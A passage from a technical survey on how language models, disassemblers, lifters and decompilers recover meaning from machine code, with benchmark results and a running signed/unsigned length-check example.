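These totals include runs in which the model had some of the source. The runs without any source are closer to real reverse engineering, and their results follow much the same pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 94 of 100 tasks from the bits and all 100 with the listing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 33 from the bits and 96 with the listing. None of the other four models solved more than 39, even with the listing.

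DeepSeek's results fit the objection about work very well. With bits only, 254 of its 500 runs hit the output limit before giving an answer, and it solved 238 of the remaining 246. So it could usually decode the program, but often hit the limit first. One task asked it to make a program return the larger of two numbers instead of the smaller, a one-byte change. It succeeded both with the bits alone, using 49,516 tokens, and with the listing, using 3,730. In the longer answer, the three instructions that mattered first appeared 82% of the way through.

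The listing cut DeepSeek's cost per solved run from 11 cents to 1.2 cents. It raised Claude Opus 5.5's cost from 5.5 to 6.4 cents, because the model's answers were already short and the listing made the prompt longer.

The other four models had problems that a disassembler couldn't fix. When given only bits, they mostly solved tasks that involved changing stored text or tables, which doesn't require reading instructions. gpt-oss-120b solved 63 of 75 such runs but only 26 of the 425 that called for changing instructions. In 20 of those 26, it got the right behaviour without changing any, for example by swapping two messages instead of reversing the test that chooses between them.

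The listing even made one kind of mistake more common. It prints each instruction with the highest byte first, the reverse of the order in the file, and these four models often copied the bytes in the wrong order. Chacón Sartori counted 228 such mistakes with the listing and 14 without it. Correcting the byte order would have solved 65 more runs.

Claude Opus 5.5 failed 11 of its 1,000 runs, and in ten of those its code differed from the compiler's by a single bit. Eight involved adding a lower limit to a program that already had an upper one. For example, a program that rejects n above 65 might also need to reject n below 16. The compiler can check both limits with one test, by subtracting 16 and rejecting n if the result, read as an unsigned number, is greater than 49. If n is 10, the result is −6, which is a very large number when read as unsigned, so the program rejects it. Claude Opus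 5.5 wrote the subtraction and the comparison correctly but kept the original *signed* condition. Since −6 is less than 49, the edited program would accept 10.

The model made this mistake repeatedly. In 60 calls on these tasks without the listing, it succeeded 17 times and kept the signed condition in all 43 failures. Writing the file in hexadecimal instead of bits made little difference. On the 200 runs with little or no source information, the model solved 194 in hexadecimal and 191 in bits, and all six hexadecimal failures kept the signed condition. With the listing, it solved all 200. So even a model that hardly needs a disassembler sometimes missed the difference between signed and unsigned without one, and someone looking for the flaw in `fits` has to notice that difference.

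Chacón Sartori ran the hexadecimal check only on Claude Opus 5.5. For the other five models, the listing may have helped partly because long strings of ones and zeros are awkward for any language model to read. A plain hexadecimal dump might have given them some of the same benefit.

The programs were also tiny. Each was compiled from 10 to 15 lines of C plus a 28-line support file, with light optimisation, no inlining and no library code. The whole file fitted into the prompt, which would be impossible for most commercial software. The hexadecimal prompts for Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 3,952 tokens. At the same number of tokens per byte, a one-megabyte program would need more than two million. A person or tool would have to choose which parts to show the model, and human analysts often go wrong when looking for the right part.

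In another respect, the test was harsher than real work, because an analyst would normally let the model use a disassembler, test its edit and try again. A disassembler is free and takes a fraction of a second to run on a file this small. Chacón Sartori recommends running it before calling the model.

Even with these limits, the results contrast sharply with those in BinMetric, where models could almost never write a working assembly program. The two success rates are not directly comparable, because editing a few bytes is a smaller task than writing a program from scratch and the instruction sets differ. But encoding instructions correctly in raw bits would have been far beyond a model that could rarely write valid assembly text. Hu and colleagues, who surveyed peer-reviewed work up to July 2026, still describe language models as having only a limited grasp of what machine code means. That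 description remains fair for four of Chacón Sartori's six models, but it is out of date for Claude Opus 5.5, at least on small programs.

### When disassembly fails

The disassembler in that experiment had an easy job, because every AArch64 instruction is four bytes long. On x86 a disassembler can lose its place if data sits among the instructions. Suppose a compiler stored the number 232 as a four-byte constant just before `fits`. The file would contain:

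```
e8 00 00 00 31 c0 83 ff 40 0f 9e c0 c3
```

The first four bytes are the constant and the other nine are the function. But `e8` is also the code for a call instruction five bytes long. A disassembler that works straight through the bytes would therefore swallow the first byte of `fits` and print something like this:

```
e8 00 00 00 31          call  (an address 822 million bytes further on)
c0 83 ff 40 0f 9e c0    rol   BYTE PTR [rbx-0x61f0bf01], 0xc0
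c3                      ret
```

All three are valid instructions, but the listing no longer shows the comparison with 64. A stripped file has no symbol to mark where the disassembler should restart. A model that receives only this listing can't answer a question about the length check, however well it reads assembly. If it also has the bytes, it can at least detect that the call's target is implausible and try a different starting point.

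Other disassemblers start at the program's entry point and follow its jumps and calls, decoding only the bytes they reach. This method skips the constant, but it can miss a function whose address the program calculates while running.

No method can correctly identify which bytes are code in every program. Bytes are code if the processor can reach them, and deciding that is as hard as deciding whether a program ever finishes. If you add a jump at the end of any program to a new block of bytes, the processor reaches that block only if the original program finishes. A perfect disassembler would therefore have to determine whether it does. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no general procedure can do this for every program, which makes the problem *undecidable*. The limit applies equally to analysts and language models.

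Compilers generate code in regular patterns and mostly keep data in a separate part of the file, so disassemblers usually handle ordinary programs well. They have more trouble with handwritten assembly and deliberately disguised code. In a packed program, they can decode the small unpacking routine but not the rest, which becomes code only when that routine runs.

One approach is to skip disassembly and train a model on the file's bytes. One advantage, according to *Byte Back*, a blog post by the security company CrowdStrike, is that the model can learn from files that resist disassembly. The approach goes back at least to 2017, when Raff, Barker and colleagues trained a neural network to detect malware from entire files, some more than two million bytes long (*Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*). A recent detector, described in *Bytes to Threats* (Eljamal and Hendawi, 2026), reaches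 98.35% accuracy, with false alarms on 1.94% of harmless files. Such detectors are useful for filtering files, but an analyst learns little about what a program does from a verdict of "malicious".

Störtz, Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Large Byte Model*, wanted a model that could take raw bytes and answer questions about them in English, rather than only give a verdict. They started with two small general models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and added 5,120 tokens for common byte sequences, which roughly halved the input length. They then trained the models on about 505,000 files with descriptions and on short pieces of machine code paired with English explanations.

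The Mistral-based model identified the file type and processor 98% of the time. The Llama-based one was better at naming a file's malware family, scoring 69%. Three general models without this training, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 74 to 81% on file type and 48 to 50% on malware family. Part of the specialised models' advantage came from seeing the same families in training, and they needed at least a few hundred examples of a family to identify it well.

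A further test suggests that the models learned much less about individual instructions. They had to pick the odd one out of a few instructions in byte form, such as a comparison among bit shifts. The Mistral-based model scored 41% and the Llama-based one 28%. Guessing would score 25% with four instructions per set or 20% with five, and the paper gives both set sizes. Both models had scored 30% before any training on bytes, so the Llama-based model, which was better at naming malware families, had not improved. It did learn something about the order of instructions, because its predictions were much worse on scrambled machine code than on real code.

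Störtz and colleagues left packed files out of their main dataset because the scrambled bytes look like noise. Packed files are among those that disassemblers handle worst, so the scores don't show that reading bytes works where disassembly fails.

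## Lifting machine code to an intermediate representation

A lifter replaces every machine instruction in a program with a few simpler operations that make all of its effects explicit, based on its developers' encoding of what each processor instruction does. For example, `cmp edi, 0x40` changes flags that don't appear in the instruction's text, so the lifter writes out those changes.

### Lifting the length check

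Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *LiftFuzz*, describe the usual procedure. After disassembly, the lifter translates one instruction at a time, using variables that stand for the processor's registers, flags and memory. It then simplifies the result. For `fits`, the translation looks something like this in a generic notation:

```
eax = 0                                  ; xor eax, eax
t   = edi - 64                           ; cmp edi, 0x40
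ZF  = (t == 0)
SF  = top bit of t
OF  = signed_overflow(edi - 64)
CF  = (edi u< 64)
al  = ZF | (SF != OF)                    ; setle al
return                                   ; ret
```

The listing omits two more flags that `cmp` sets, and the flags that `xor` sets, because `cmp` overwrites them straight away.

When n is −1, t is −65, so SF is 1 while ZF and OF are 0. Because SF and OF differ, `al` becomes 1.

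To simplify the code, the lifter first deletes CF, which nothing reads. It can then replace the test on the other flags with a single comparison. If the true difference n − 64 fits in 32 bits, OF is 0 and SF gives the correct sign, so the two flags differ exactly when n is less than 64. If the difference doesn't fit, OF is 1 and the stored result has the wrong sign. SF is then 0 when the true difference is negative, so again the flags differ exactly when n is less than 64. ZF covers the case where n equals 64. The whole calculation therefore becomes:

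```
al = (edi s<= 64)
```

Lifters don't always manage this. Zhou and colleagues show that the lifter Revng translates `jg`, a jump that tests the opposite condition to `setle`, differently depending on what precedes it. When `jg` came straight after a comparison, Revng produced four lines of IR containing one signed comparison. When two other instructions came in between, it produced 13 lines, which called a helper function to compute the flags and then extracted the relevant bits. A drawback of simplifying is that it breaks the link between each line of IR and the instruction it came from.

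### The main representations

The IRs that binary-analysis tools use have a lot in common. *Get rid of inline assembly through verification-oriented lifting* (2019) describes one with just three kinds of instruction (assignments, jumps and conditionals), which is enough to express what x86 and Arm programs do. The better-known IRs differ mainly in how much work the tool has already done on the code. Here is the comparison from `fits` in each, slightly simplified:

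| Representation | Where it is used | The comparison |
|---|---|---|
| VEX | angr | `CmpLE32S(t1, 0x40)` |
| P-code | Ghidra | `INT_SLESSEQUAL EDI, 0x40` |
| LLVM IR | Clang, McSema, RetDec | `icmp sle i32 %n, 64` |
| Low-level IL | Binary Ninja | `edi s<= 0x40` |
| Medium-level IL | Binary Ninja | `arg1 s<= 0x40` |
| High-level IL | Binary Ninja | `return arg1 s<= 0x40` |

VEX comes from Valgrind, a tool that checks running programs for memory errors. The open-source analysis framework angr also uses VEX. On x86, VEX records the last operation that set the flags and calculates a condition from it only when a later instruction needs that condition.

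P-code is more literal. Its raw form calculates each flag on a separate line, and Ghidra's decompiler later reduces those lines to the comparison in the table.

LLVM IR is the intermediate representation used by the Clang compiler. It adds types and allows only one assignment to each variable, so a tool can always trace where a value came from. Its integer types don't record whether a number is signed. As in machine code, that depends on the operation, so `sle` compares signed numbers and `ule` compares unsigned ones. Existing compiler tools can work on code lifted to LLVM IR, and Clang's back end can compile it for a different processor.

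Binary Ninja's low-level IR still refers to registers. The medium level replaces registers and stack slots with variables and lists the arguments of each call, so `[rbp-4]` in an unoptimised build would become an ordinary variable. The high level rebuilds loops and if-statements and combines short steps into longer expressions. This level is close to decompiled code and depends on the same guesses about types and structure, though it still marks signed comparisons, as in `s<=`.

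### Two ways for a model to use an IR

An analysis written for an IR can work on programs for any processor the lifter supports. Because the IR makes every effect explicit, the analysis can also follow values reliably. *Data-flow analysis* traces each value from where the program sets it to wherever the program uses it. In the network program, it could establish that the n tested in `fits` is the same n that later sets the length of a copy.

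*Symbolic execution* runs the program with a symbol in place of a number and collects the conditions for reaching each point. In the buffer example, where the copying code treats n as unsigned, the copy overruns the 64-byte buffer when both of these hold:

n s<= 64 and n u> 64

A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying such conditions, can return n = −1, though any negative number satisfies both.

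A language model could read the IR as text instead of assembly, or it could read only the result of a conventional analysis of the IR, such as "n = −1 passes the check and overruns the buffer". Lifted code can be long, and models have seen little of it in training, but these problems mainly affect the first approach. An error in the lifter would affect both.

Conventional tools also have trouble with lifted code. According to *No More Translation at Runtime* (2026), instruction-by-instruction lifting adds extra code and leaves out types, which hinders automated analysis. McSema, an open-source lifter from x86-64 to LLVM IR, surrounds the program with code that moves values between the real machine and the simulated one. The recompiled program needs this wrapper to run, but *Proving LTL Properties of Bitvector Programs and Decompiled Binaries (Extended)* (2021) describes tracing values back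 through it as both unnecessary and nearly impossible for verification tools. Existing lifters often fail to produce valid LLVM IR at all, according to *BIT Empowering Binary Analysis through the LLVM Toolchain* (2026).

### Errors in the lifter

A mistake in a lifter can be very hard to notice. Suppose its developers forgot the overflow flag and lifted `setle` as `al = ZF | SF`. The lifted `fits` would give the wrong answer only for the 64 lowest values of n, where the subtraction overflows. That is one input in 67 million, so a test with 100,000 random values of n would have about a 0.15% chance of catching the mistake.

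Testing each instruction separately works better because the tester can choose the flags. *Deterministic Fully-Static Whole-Binary Translation without Heuristics* (2026) describes Elevator, a binary translator whose developers compared the translation of each x86 instruction with a real processor on over 100,000 inputs. The inputs included boundary values and combinations of flags. A test with SF at 0 and OF at 1 would expose the faulty `setle`.

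Researchers have found errors in widely used lifters. In 2017, Kim, Faerevaag and colleagues reported 24 previously unknown errors in three lifters. In *Scalable Validation of Binary Lifters* (2020), Dasgupta, Dinesh and colleagues used a solver to check whether McSema's translation of an instruction matched a formal description of that instruction for every possible input. They found 29 instructions that McSema lifted wrongly, and its developers confirmed all of them.

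The same researchers then checked whole functions from a set of LLVM test programs by comparing McSema's output with a reference built from instructions they had already validated. Of the 2,348 functions, 2,254 matched. The method's false-alarm rate of about 4% would account for the other 94, so they were not necessarily wrong.

A lifter can translate individual instructions correctly and still mistranslate them in combination, as Revng's varying treatment of `jg` suggests. Zhou and colleagues trained a small language model on assembly to generate realistic instruction sequences, then ran each original sequence and its lifted version on a processor. They found 26 inconsistencies in three lifters, and developers had confirmed ten of them. An earlier method found only three inconsistencies with a thousand times as many tests.

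None of these counts measures how likely a lifter is to mislead someone about a particular program. Dasgupta and colleagues' result for whole functions is reassuring for ordinary compiled code, but they excluded obfuscated programs, and their description of LLVM IR didn't cover floating-point arithmetic. With a lifter, two translations have to be right, from machine code to IR and from IR to the solver's formulas. BinSym, the tool in *Accurate and Extensible Symbolic Execution of Binary Code* (2024), avoids the need for a lifter by working from a formal description of the instructions.

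### How well models follow an IR

An IR makes explicit what assembly leaves implicit, which could make it easier for a model to interpret, but a shortage of training data may limit this advantage. *LLM Translation of Compiler Intermediate Representation* (Valenzuela Ramirez, Gutierrez-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reports that datasets for training models on code consist overwhelmingly of languages such as Python and Java, and that compiler IR makes up only a marginal share.

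Early models did much worse on IR than on source code. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations?* (a different team from Nova's), gave five models 164 small C++ programs as LLVM IR. GPT-4 correctly drew the whole control-flow graph, which shows the possible routes through a program, for 39 of them. The models also had to predict whether statements about each program's results were true. GPT-4 judged every statement correctly for 59 programs when given the IR and for 118 when given the source code. Code Llama did so for 44 and 131.

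The models' explanations suggest why. They typically described a program in five to seven broad steps and skipped details, in one case recognising a sort but missing the step that removed strings of odd length. For 35 programs, GPT-4 guessed from the function's name or the expected results. A stripped binary would have no such names, so these scores may overstate how well the models would reverse-engineer one. Several models also failed to finish many tasks because the IR didn't fit in their context windows, though this is less of a problem with today's models.

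*MLIRBench* (Maganti, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 1,768 pairs of programs, each a program and an altered copy, in MLIR, a family of IRs common in machine learning. The models had to predict what both programs would output, then say whether the two behaved the same, differed or failed with an error. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 92.65% of pairs correctly, but another language model gave its output predictions only 5.04 out of 10.

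The label score makes the models look better than they are, because about 65% of the pairs behaved the same and a model could score about 65% by always answering "equivalent". The nine models averaged 74.59%. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised only 69% of the pairs that ran but behaved differently, and it called 84 of those pairs equivalent. Someone looking for a wrong comparison in a length check needs to notice that kind of difference.

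Both studies used IR generated from source code, whereas Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues gave their models IR lifted from binaries. Neither study included Claude Opus 5.5 or a comparable model. Opus 5.5's success at editing raw machine code suggests that these scores understate what the best models can now do with IR.

Training can remove much of the unfamiliarity. Valenzuela Ramirez and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on about 323,000 examples of the same code in GCC's IR and in LLVM IR. When the model translated coding-competition programs from GCC's IR to LLVM IR, training raised the share of translations that passed the programs' tests from 0.02% to 63%. The much larger gpt-oss-120b scored 19%.

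### Models that do the lifting

A language model can also write the IR directly from assembly. Meta's LLM Compiler (2024), trained on LLVM IR and assembly, was an early attempt. Valenzuela Ramirez and colleagues tested it on their translation task, which it had not learned. On the competition programs, 81% of its output compiled but only 0.45% passed the tests, so it had evidently learned to write valid IR without preserving what the program did.

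*ATLAS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out another problem with using LLM Compiler on binaries. The model was trained on compiler-generated assembly with labels and symbol names, most of which are missing from the disassembly of a stripped binary. In the one example the paper shows, LLM Compiler's output left values undefined and lost an if-else.

Their own system, ATLAS, starts from disassembly. Its goal is to turn an optimised binary into the LLVM IR that Clang would have produced with optimisation off, which keeps branches and variables closer to the source. ATLAS divides the work among three agents:

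- The Lift agent splits a function into regions such as loops and branches. For each region it looks up similar assembly in a database of 285,000 examples, using Nova to measure similarity, and a general-purpose model then drafts the IR with those examples in view.
- The Advisor agent reads error messages from LLVM's checking tools, along with any failed tests, and proposes repairs to the lines involved.
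- The Validation agent applies the repairs and runs the checks again, for up to five rounds.

Zhu and colleagues compared ATLAS, running on Gemini-3, with two rule-based lifters and five general-purpose models. The table shows the share of 164 small functions whose IR compiled and passed the tests, averaged over four optimisation levels. A dash means the tool doesn't support that processor.

| System | x86-64 | ARM64 | RISC-V |
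|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 94.5% | 94.2% | 80.6% |
| MCTOLL (rule-based) | 62.1% | – | – |
| RetDec (rule-based) | 45.3% | 0.5% | – |
| Gemini-3 | 30.2% | 29.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.9% | 8.7% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.1% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 8.3% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 4.4% | 3.5% | 2.9% |

On 500 other short programs, ATLAS scored between 90% and 95.4%, depending on the processor. RetDec's output for ARM64 compiled 92.8% of the time but almost never passed, which looks more like one systematic fault than many separate mistakes.

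Most of ATLAS's advantage over plain Gemini-3 comes from the examples and the repairs. On x86-64, Gemini-3 passed 30.2% of the time alone and 56.9% with the Lift agent's examples. One round of repairs raised this to 78.4%, and five rounds to 94.5%. The general-purpose models in the table had one attempt and no error messages, so the comparison reflects the value of feedback more than how well those models understand assembly.

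The 94.5% also depends on the repair agents having access to tests written by people, which an analyst with only a binary wouldn't have. ATLAS scored 88.0% without any tests and 89.5% with tests it generated by running the original binary. Both scores are still far above those of the rule-based lifters. ATLAS did worse on longer code, passing 76.9% of the 56 cases with more than 200 instructions, compared with 10.7% for RetDec. The full five rounds cost about 4.5 cents per function.

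On x86-64, the control-flow graph of ATLAS's output exactly matched the reference's in only 26.9% of functions, though it was close in most of the others.

Zhu and colleagues also fed the lifted IR to SVF, a conventional tool that works out which pointers may refer to the same memory. SVF finished on 85.5% of the functions from ATLAS, 82.5% of those from RetDec, and 81.7% when a model called LLM4Decompile first wrote C code and Clang compiled that to IR. These gaps are small, but ATLAS had a clearer lead on an index of how much pointer structure SVF could recover, scoring 132.9 against 107.1 for RetDec and 80.4 for LLM4Decompile. Some of that lead may come from the unoptimised style, which keeps variables in memory and so gives SVF more pointers to follow. The researchers didn't pass SVF's findings to a language model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would answer questions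 about a binary better with them.

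## Decompiling, and how far the result can be trusted

A decompiler infers much of what it adds to lifted code, because a stripped binary doesn't record variables, types or loops. In *D-Helix*, Zou, Khan and colleagues (2024) counted 151 heuristics in Ghidra, rules that usually work but aren't guaranteed to. Decompilers commonly apply such rules to a single instruction hundreds of times before they print anything.

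### From lifted code to pseudocode

*Variable recovery* groups registers and stack slots into variables, so `edi` and `[rbp-4]` in an unoptimised build of `fits` both become `arg1`. When one register holds unrelated values at different times, the decompiler has to print two variables for it.

*Type inference* decides what kind of value each variable holds, based on how the program uses it. A value used as an address is a pointer, and `setle` suggests a signed number. Calls to library functions also help, because their declared types are public. But the evidence can conflict. Suppose the compiler inlines `fits` into a caller that then copies n bytes with the C function `memcpy`. The comparison treats n as signed, but `memcpy` declares its length as unsigned. A decompiler can choose `unsigned int` and still print correct code if it adds a conversion, as in `(int)arg1 <= 64`. Without the conversion,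 the comparison would be unsigned and give a different result for negative values.

*Control-flow structuring* turns jumps between basic blocks into if-statements and loops. Some code doesn't fit these patterns, such as code written with `goto`, C's jump statement. *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues* (Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the research decompiler Phoenix printed a `goto` in such cases, while another, DREAM, duplicated some of the code to avoid one. Attempts to make the structure more readable can change what the code does. Zou and colleagues tested a function that searched a list and returned the matching entry. The open-source tool angr lost the test for a match, so its version returned the first entry whether or not it matched.

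*Printing* writes the result as C, and even this step can go wrong. In one case, Ghidra had recovered the types correctly but printed the test `code < 0xff` as `code < -1`. The variable was an unsigned byte, so the original test was true for every value except 255, while the printed test could never be true. Ghidra's developers fixed the bug in version 10.2.

### What a wrong type does to the length check

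Suppose a decompiler infers the wrong type for `fits` and prints this:

```c
bool sub_1130(unsigned int arg1)
{
    return arg1 <= 64;
}
```

A reader checking the case where n is −1 will convert it to the unsigned number 4,294,967,295. That is more than 64, so the function appears to return false and the program appears to reject the message. The reader reports that the length check is safe. But the processor still runs `setle`, so the function returns 1 and the copy overruns the buffer. The pseudocode doesn't look suspicious, because `unsigned int` is a sensible type for a length. If the pseudocode instead showed an unsigned length as signed, the reader would report a flaw that doesn't exist.

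According to *ASAP*, the evidence that a number is signed in a heavily optimised binary may lie in conditional-set instructions such as `setle` or in branches that depend on flags. If the decompiler misinterprets these instructions, its output may look plausible but fail on negative inputs.

Zou and colleagues found a related mistake in Ghidra. The original code stored a character in a signed byte and tested whether it was less than 128, which is always true. Ghidra printed a test for less than −128, which is never true. The error came from a sequence of steps:

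1. The lifted code contained the opposite test, `128 <= x`.
2. One rule rewrote this as `127 < x`, to avoid having two kinds of comparison.
3. Because 127 fits in a signed byte, another rule reduced the constant from 32 bits to 8.
4. A readability step reversed the condition to `x < 128` but left the constant at 8 bits, where the bits for 128 mean −128.

Turning off either of the two rules in steps 2 and 3 fixed the output.

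### How often conventional decompilers are wrong

Dramko and colleagues compared decompiled functions with their original source, using code from open-source projects on GitHub. They worked mainly with Hex-Rays, IDA Pro's decompiler, and checked their categories on Ghidra, angr and RetDec. They counted a difference as a *fidelity issue* if it changed the function's behaviour or expressed the same behaviour in a way that C programmers rarely would. They ended up with 52 labels in 15 top-level categories:

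| Category | Example or meaning | Would correct types allow a mechanical fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect identifier name | `a1` instead of `encoder` | For type names only |
| Non-idiomatic dereference | Address arithmetic instead of `current->next` | Yes |
| Unaligned code | Extra or missing code | – |
| Typecast issues | Extra or missing type conversions | Yes |
| Nonequivalent expression | A call with an extra argument | – |
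| Unaligned variable | Extra or missing variables | – |
| Non-idiomatic literal | The text `"}\n"` printed as 2685 | – |
| Obfuscated control flow | A `while` loop printed as an odd `for` loop | – |
| Global variable issues | One global structure split into several variables | Yes |
| Expanded symbol | A number instead of `sizeof` | – |
| Decompiler-specific macros | `LODWORD` | – |
| Abuse of memory layout | Two fields set to zero as if they were one | Yes |
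| Incorrect return behaviour | A return value the original didn't have | – |
| Decomposed composite variable | An array printed as separate variables | Yes |
| Type-dependent nonequivalent expression | Arithmetic that is right only for the wrong type | Yes |

Many of these defects make code tedious to read without making it wrong. The last column shows that ordinary program analysis could repair six whole categories and part of a seventh if type inference supplied the correct types. The taxonomy is less useful for estimating how often errors occur, because its sample may not represent software in general, as Dramko and colleagues warn.

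Zou and colleagues measured errors directly with their tool D-Helix, which recompiles each decompiled function and uses symbolic execution to compare it with the IR lifted from the original binary. It flagged 4,515 functions as wrong out of about 93,000 that Ghidra and angr had decompiled from 2,004 files.

The apparent error rate of about 5% is misleading. Many functions wouldn't compile even after automatic repairs, so D-Helix compared only about 52,500. It flagged 443 of 36,628 for Ghidra (1.2%) and 4,071 of 15,877 for angr (26%). At the time, angr's decompiler didn't support the family of instructions that includes `setle`. In one example, it turned `return a < 26` into `return a`.

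The rate for Ghidra is probably too low, since about 28% of its functions never compiled, mostly because of type or data-structure problems. D-Helix also treats the lifted IR as correct, so it can't find lifter errors, and it mainly compares return values. *Bin2Wrong* (2025) instead varied the source code, compiler, optimisation and file format of test programs. It found 48 new bugs, 30 of them confirmed, across seven free and commercial decompilers, and prompted a major redesign of Binary Ninja's decompiler.

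### From one-shot translation to test feedback

A language model can replace a conventional decompiler by translating assembly directly into C (*end-to-end*), or it can rewrite a decompiler's pseudocode as cleaner C (*refinement*). LLM4Decompile (2024) trained versions of the source-code model DeepSeek-Coder for both tasks, some starting from x86-64 assembly and others from Ghidra's pseudocode. Each version wrote its answer in one pass, with no chance to test or correct it.

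*SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 methods from 2024 to 2026 and describes how the field moved away from single attempts. DeGPT (2024) used a general model to propose edits to pseudocode and accepted each edit only if it passed a check on its meaning. DecLLM (2025) added a repair loop that compiled and ran the recovered code, then returned compiler errors, memory errors and differences in output to the model, for up to 15 rounds.

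Several 2026 systems work in a similar way. Agent4Decompile has separate model roles for fixing syntax, compilation and execution errors. AutoDecompiler was trained to use compiler messages and test results over up to three turns. Single-pass methods also advanced. SK2Decompile uses one model to recover a function's structure and another to choose names. *FidelityGPT* (2025) looks for distortions in the pseudocode, such as type errors and redundant variables, and corrects them.

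Kohli and colleagues ran seven of the methods on 500 C functions, each compiled for nine processors at five optimisation levels, with and without symbols. That made 45,000 samples per method. The methods that use a general model all ran on Gemma 4 31B.

| Method | Input | Compiles and can be called | Passes the tests | Recompiles to the same machine code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | Pseudocode | 64% | 58% | 22% |
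| FidelityGPT | Pseudocode | 47% | 35% | 17% |
| SK2Decompile | Pseudocode | 53% | 33% | 19% |
| LLM4Decompile | Pseudocode | 42% | 26% | 14% |
| DeGPT | Pseudocode | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| SCCDEC | Assembly | 18% | 7% | 6% |
| LLM4Decompile | Assembly | 14% | 5% | 4% |
| Nova | Assembly | 9% | 3% | 3% |

The low scores for assembly partly reflect the choice of processors, since those three models had trained only on x86-64.

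Agent4Decompile's lead comes largely from feedback. In a separate experiment on 50 functions at two optimisation levels, Kohli and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B one round of compiler errors, which raised the share of functions passing the tests from 47% to 59%. When the model reviewed its code without a compiler, the share rose only to 51%. Compiler errors contain no new information about the binary, so many of the failed functions must have been nearly right. The repairs also made the code harder to read, because the model added defensive code to get it to compile.

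To count in the first column of percentages, a function must do more than compile. It can compile on its own and still have the wrong *signature*, its list of argument and return types, so that the rest of the program can't call it. Kohli and colleagues found that models were better at writing code that compiles than at recovering the right signature, a problem that ordinary compilation rates don't reveal.

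Success also depends on the source language. Given one round of compiler errors as feedback, Gemma produced working C for 59% of binaries compiled from C, but 27% for C++, 10% for Rust and 7% for Go. Results for C may therefore be a poor guide to the many commercial programs written in other languages.

### Code that compiles but behaves differently

Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) argue in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* that passing a benchmark's tests is weaker evidence than it may seem. One of their examples is `decode6`, a function that divides an image into columns six pixels wide, plus a last column for the remaining width. It comes from ExeBench, a widely used collection of C functions, with ten tests, none of which uses a number above 124 or reaches the last column.

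The code produced by LLM4Decompile and SK2Decompile passed all ten tests, but both versions were wrong. SK2Decompile's version used one variable for both the standard column width and the width of the last column, so for position 100 in a 16-by-8 image it returned the coordinates (8, −2) instead of (12, 6).

LLM4Decompile made a subtler mistake. The original function divides the position by 6 × height and checks whether the result has reached the last column. LLM4Decompile's version checks whether the position is at least 6 × height × the number of full columns. The two tests are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but the product can overflow a 64-bit integer. With a width of 10¹⁰ and a height of 10⁹, it wraps around to a negative number, so the function puts position 0 in the last column.

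Liu and colleagues built a tool to find such errors automatically. It compiles the original source and runs it under a fuzzer, a program that generates many inputs and keeps those that reach new code. It then runs the recovered function on the same inputs. The two functions match only if they return the same value, write the same data and leave global variables with the same values on every input. A new crash or a hang also counts as a mismatch.

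They applied this to eight systems, one of them in two configurations, and to Ghidra and Hex-Rays alone. The test set included 2,511 functions from four existing benchmarks. On these, 4.9% of the recovered functions that passed every supplied test still diverged. That rate was highest for Nova, at 13% on one benchmark. Ghidra and Hex-Rays diverged on at most 4% of functions in each benchmark, while LLM4Decompile diverged on 13% to 21%.

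The other two sets are closer to real reverse engineering. One has 291 functions from open-source libraries on GitHub, and the other has 287 functions with publicly disclosed security flaws. For the flawed functions, the tool also checked whether an input that crashed the original still crashed the recovered version.

| System | Input | GitHub: compiles | GitHub: matches | Flawed code: compiles | Flawed code: matches | Flawed code: crash disappears |
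|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | Binary | 75% | 74% | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| Hex-Rays | Binary | 81% | 78% | 23% | 19% | 1% |
| LLM4Decompile | Ghidra | 90% | 62% | 64% | 38% | 9% |
| DeGPT, with a Qwen model | Ghidra | 74% | 69% | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Hex-Rays | 80% | 71% | 31% | 25% | 3% |
| SK2Decompile | Hex-Rays | 41% | 32% | 11% | 7% | 2% |
| Idioms | Hex-Rays | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
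| GLM-5.2 | Assembly | 41% | 28% | 23% | 8% | 4% |
| Nova | Assembly | 11% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| AutoDecompiler | Assembly | 7% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| SLaDe | Assembly | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

On the GitHub functions, refining Ghidra's output with LLM4Decompile meant that more functions compiled but fewer were correct. Ghidra alone got 77 functions right that LLM4Decompile got wrong or failed to compile, while LLM4Decompile got 42 right that Ghidra did not. Only five of LLM4Decompile's 82 divergences were already in Ghidra's output.

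LLM4Decompile compares better on the flawed functions, where it matched the original 38% of the time, compared with 27% for Ghidra. But the crash had disappeared in 25 of its 183 functions that compiled, which is a serious problem for someone looking for security flaws. A model refining `fits`, for example, might add a check that n isn't negative, which would improve the code but hide the original's flaw.

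Liu and colleagues tested mostly small specialised models, so these results don't show how the strongest general models would do. GLM-5.2, the large general model in their test, was much closer to Hex-Rays than LLM4Decompile was to Ghidra.

### Invented fields, types and functions

A conventional decompiler often marks information it can't recover. Ghidra prints `undefined4` for a four-byte value of unknown type, and Hex-Rays prints expressions such as `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)`, the 32-bit value 40 bytes past the address in `a1`. Most refinement models in Liu and colleagues' study removed the great majority of these placeholders. A model has to replace them with something, such as a field called `length` in a data structure called `message`.

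Liu and colleagues checked each output for fields, types and called functions whose names appeared in neither the model's input nor the original source. On the GitHub set, 53% of the compiled functions with such additions diverged, compared with 20% of those without. On the flawed functions, the rates were 59% and 31%.

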